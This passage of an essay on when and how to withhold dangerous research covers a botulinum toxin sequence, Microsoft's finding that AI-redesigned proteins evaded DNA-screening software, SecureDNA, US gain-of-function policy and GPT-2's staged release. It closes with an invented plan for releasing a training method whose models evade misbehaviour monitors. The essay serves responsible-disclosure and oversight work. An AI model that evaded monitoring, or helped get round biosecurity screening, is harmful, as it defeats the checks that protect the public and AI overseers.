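In October 2013, scientists at California's public health department reported a new botulinum toxin from a patient with infant botulism. In their tests, existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the scientists wanted to withhold until doctors had a treatment.

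The danger turned out to be smaller than the first report suggested. Other researchers questioned whether the toxin was a new type, and by 2015 a second study had found that existing antitoxins could neutralise it. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that scientists then renamed it from type H to FA. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues re-examined it at the University of Wisconsin and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (*Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, 2016). The original concern still had some basis, because the antitoxins worked less well against this toxin than against the standard ones.

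The sequence became public after just over a year. The discoverers kept credit for finding the toxin but lost the name they had given it and their claim to have found the first new type in four decades. It is hard to say whether withholding the sequence delayed the correction, since laboratories with access could still test the toxin. But withholding it excluded everyone else who might have noticed the similarity to known toxins. An author who withholds something because it is dangerous should therefore have someone else check the danger early.

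### Microsoft and IBBIS

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for known hazards. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found, in entirely computational work, that openly available AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that this software no longer recognised it. They told a few people in government and industry about the problem, and the DNA companies had a first fix within one or two weeks, Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast. The group then extended the tests to 72 proteins and, around July 2024, informed the industry's international consortium, which now has more than 40 members.

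Deciding what to release, and how, took much longer than the repair. Wittmann said it took between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some experts wanted full disclosure, and others thought the group should share nothing. A cautious preprint appeared in December 2024. When the group submitted its paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the omitted details. The version published on October 2, 2025, restored much of what the preprint had left out and put the rest under managed access, run by the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

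The restricted material has three tiers, in rising order of concern:

1. the redesigned protein sequences
2. those sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught
3. the software that produced them

According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said most people who have a reason to use the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one should get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can reply. The scheme also provides for declassifying material when the risk falls and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep it running.

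There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has accepted or how long it takes to decide. Other managed-access schemes have been slow. PhysioNet, an archive of medical data, warned in *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) that staff changes would cause significant delays. An EU scheme for access to technology platforms' internal data opened in October 2025. By May 2026 it had received almost 50 requests, but no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). An endowment like Microsoft's may prevent delays caused by staff changes, but only a deadline for decisions would address waits like those in the EU scheme.

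Under managed access, a leak also becomes more likely as more people are approved. If each of 20 approved users had an independent 3 percent chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be 46 percent. Managed access is therefore less suitable for material that must never get out than for material that would make misuse somewhat easier.

### SecureDNA

SecureDNA checks DNA orders against a list of hazards. It hides the orders because customers' designs may be trade secrets, and it hides the list because a readable one could help an attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes the system and reports a test on 67 million letters of DNA from companies in the United States, Europe and China.

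In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short pieces and converts each piece, x, into a number, h(x).
2. It disguises the number by raising it to a random power, r, which gives h(x)ʳ.
3. Several servers each hold part of a secret key, k. Together they turn the disguised number into h(x)ʳᵏ without learning x.
4. The company's software removes r, which leaves h(x)ᵏ.
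5. A database holds h(y)ᵏ for every hazard y. If one of these equals h(x)ᵏ, the system flags the order.

The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from h(x)ᵏ to k. The system hides the hazard list from the company and the order from the servers. Laboratories with a good reason to order something on the list can get an exemption through a chain of certificates that runs from a Swiss foundation through national authorities and local safety officers to individual researchers.

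The design still depends on ordinary internet security. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) concludes that if the standard encryption on its connections failed, an attacker could intercept the traffic between the two sides, and the system would then guarantee only that orders stay secret. The system also offers no protection against companies and customers who don't use it. The latest US rules on DNA screening cover only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

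A discoverer could use a system like this to have a new hazard blocked without publishing it. Ruth could not do this with her method, because a customer who wants DNA usually has to order a particular sequence from a supplier, while a programmer can write the same training method in many ways and run it on the company's own computers.

### US policy in 2025 and 2026

The H5N1 dispute led the US government to review risky biology earlier. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that on March 29, 2012, the day before the advisory board reversed its advice, the White House issued a policy on research that could be used for both good and harm. The government paused funding for some experiments from 2014 to 2017, then began reviewing them case by case. It wrote a broader policy in 2024.

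In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and to replace the 2024 policy. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, and bans federal funding for work that would have any of seven kinds of result, such as making an agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). Work that might have such a result needs a favourable review first.

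Scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project falls under the policy. A committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national body then advises the funder, within 90 days if practicable. Members of both bodies must have no conflicts of interest. Institutions must also report privately funded risky work, and the government promises to treat this information as confidential business information where appropriate. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

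The policy gave the government until October 18 to set up the national body and until November 17 to issue guidance. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to form their committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the new review system are in place. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight and worries that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, for its article *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safe facilities instead of risking a ban on useful research.

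Publication gets much less attention. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers but does not require it. It also does not prohibit purely computational research unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved, so a study like Microsoft's could probably still go ahead. Ruth's method has nothing to do with biology, so the policy does not apply to it.

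### Whether scientists comply

Few cases reached reviewers under the earlier rules. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats H5N1 as an exception in a system that identified very little worrying research. Under the rules adopted in 2017, the US health department had reviewed only a handful of projects by early 2023. Such research may be rare, or the definitions may have been too narrow to catch it. Some scientists may also have described their work in ways that kept it out of review, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

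A dispute in 2022 shows how a scientist can avoid review without breaking a rule. Boston University carried out an experiment on modified coronaviruses, and officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said they had not known about it in advance. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them because it had funded the experiment itself.

The new policy relies on scientists to state whether their own projects are risky. Each year, the national body may audit up to 25 percent of the statements that a project is not risky. At that maximum, a false statement would have a 75 percent chance of escaping an audit, and a scientist who made five would have a 24 percent chance of never being audited. The threat of losing five years' funding may still deter most people, but it may also drive careful scientists away from harmless topics close to those the policy counts as risky. In the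 Huxiu article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

These reviews are mostly a condition of government funding, so they are a poor guide to whether a company would volunteer for one. The voluntary evidence comes from Microsoft's case, where the authors sought out reviewers themselves. But Microsoft does not sell DNA, and publishing the weakness did not harm any of its products.

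### Staged release in AI

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce spam and false news, so it published only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model on November 5, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had trained and released their own version of the full model.

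OpenAI held back the largest models but published a paper explaining the approach, which was enough for outsiders to copy it. The nine months gave researchers some time to study detection and misuse, but the copying showed that withholding a model provides only limited protection once its method is public.

AI companies still use restricted releases. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before such models became common. Anthropic's public ledger of hashed software flaws is a more precise example of staged release, because each entry moves through fixed stages. Anthropic and OpenAI's December 5 statement on weaknesses in cryptography is closer to Ruth's problem because the companies are withholding methods, but they told the government first.

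| Case | Held back | From whom | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 plan, 2011 | Details needed to repeat the work | All but approved researchers | No end date; dropped after three months | Journals, on the board's advice |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Genetic sequence | The public | Just over a year | Authors and journal |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger models | The public | Nine months | OpenAI |
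| Microsoft, 2025 | Sequences, test results and software | All but approved applicants | Until the risk falls | IBBIS |
| Anthropic's flaw reports, 2026 | Descriptions of flaws | All but those who can fix them | Up to 135 days after the report | Anthropic |

Biologists and AI researchers have started to combine these approaches. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes matching access to the risk of each tool. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this with a proposal to sort biological training data into five levels, and raises concerns about what the security requirements would cost university laboratories.

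### Credit for the delayed parts

An author can earn credit for a withheld part of her work if other people can see that it exists, when she had it and how to cite it. *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's public page, now lists Microsoft's confidential report beside the *Science* paper, with the report's date, October 27, 2023. DNA companies that saw the early results could confirm roughly when the team had them. The plutonium papers held back during the Second World War also appeared with their original dates, and Google's hashes establish a date for its hidden quantum circuits.

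Some research archives will publish a restricted dataset's title, authors, description and permanent identifier while keeping the files closed, so people who get access can cite it like any other publication. The access agreement could require them to name Ruth, but she should not demand co-authorship, because that would give her influence over anyone who wanted to criticise the method.

Approved users might also publish Ruth's next result before she does. FDZ at the IQB (2026), a German archive of education research data, lets depositors reserve particular research questions for a set time, during which applicants may not work on them. Ruth could similarly reserve the question of how to make her method even more efficient, while leaving everyone free to study its dangers.

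None of this helps much if the method is never released. In that case, her employer could agree to count the method like a published paper when setting her pay and considering her for promotion. This would be a modern version of Szilard's proposal to compensate physicists who kept quiet about uranium.

### Does withholding block replication?

Scientists find mistakes by repeating one another's work, which they cannot do when a method is withheld. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, argue that funders and journals should discourage "the use of biosecurity as an excuse to not share new methods". They would rather have every DNA order screened and recorded. Their objection to secrecy also applies to Ruth's company, which could call a method "too dangerous to publish" to protect a trade secret or hide a weak result.

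Horvitz replies that managed access allows approved scientists to replicate and extend the work. This is reasonable in principle, but there seem to be no published examples yet of an independent group doing so with the IBBIS material. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested part of the claim another way, through laboratory experiments with harmless proteins in place of dangerous ones. Several of them had worked on the original study, so this was not a fully independent check either.

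Managed access answers the objection only if critics can get access. The author should not help decide who gets it, and those who do decide should give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals, as IBBIS promises to do. Ruth's company could go further and have one outside group try to repeat her main result before the paper appears, with the right to publish whether it succeeded. The wider public would still have to trust that group, and some mistakes would go unnoticed until the full release. These drawbacks of secrecy are a good reason to set a date for ending it.

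### Ruth's release plan

Suppose Ruth's review starts on January 18, 2027. On March 15, the reviewers report that a standard monitoring program catches 95 percent of planted misbehaviour in ordinary models but only 60 percent in hers. During the time allowed for repairs, she adds a final phase of training that rewards readable working. The program then catches 93 percent, but the saving falls from tenfold to sixfold.

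The repair makes the company's own models safer, but the recipe is still unsafe to publish because anyone who read it could leave out the last phase and get the cheaper, less readable version. The company therefore decides to withhold the recipe until monitoring programs can also handle the unrepaired models. Ruth and these figures are invented, but the plan could suit other methods with a removable safeguard.

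| Date | Step | Who sees the new material | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | Provisional patent application, hash of the full description, recipe in escrow | Patent office only | Company |
| January 18 | Review begins | Reviewers, under an NDA | Company |
| March 15 | Verdict | Company | Reviewers |
| June 1 | Repaired and unrepaired models, with tests | Five research groups that pass a check | Academic reviewer and neutral person |
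| September 1 | Paper on the monitoring problem, reviewers' verdict, first product | Everyone | Company; reviewers control their verdict |
| December 1 | Full recipe, if the release test is met | Everyone | Neutral person |
| January 11, 2028 | Deadline for the full patent application | Patent office | Company |

The five groups work on better monitoring programs. They receive models and tests but not the instructions for making more models, and they do not need to know that the method saves money. If each group had a 3 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 14 percent, but a leak would expose only the models and tests.

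The September paper includes Ruth's name, the hash of the recipe, a citable entry for the restricted models and an acknowledgment that names the reviewers. It also lists what it leaves out and when the company expects to publish the rest. Releasing the paper, the verdict and the product on the same day keeps competitors from getting a hint months before Ruth gets any credit.

To pass the release test, a publicly available monitoring program must catch at least 90 percent of planted misbehaviour in the unrepaired models, on tests that the reviewers choose. If none passes by December 1, the neutral person can postpone publication of the recipe once, to March 1, 2028, and the company can then publish it only if a program has passed. The company must still decide by January 11 whether to file for the patent. If it files, the patent office will normally publish the application around July 11,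 2028, so the company would have to withdraw it before then to keep the recipe secret.

The plan also needs a rule for what to do if a rival publishes the same method first. The company would immediately release the repair and the best available monitoring program. Ruth would open her commitment to show what she had in January, and the company would then release the recipe, since withholding it would no longer protect anybody.

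She has a fair chance of needing that rule. If rivals finish at the earlier rate of 5 percent a month, there is a 31 percent chance that one publishes between the start of the review and her September paper, rising to 41 percent by the time she releases the full recipe in December. Most of this risk comes from the staged release rather than the review. If the reviewers had found no serious danger, she could have published everything on March 30, after the two weeks for correcting errors, with an 11 percent chance that a rival had published first.
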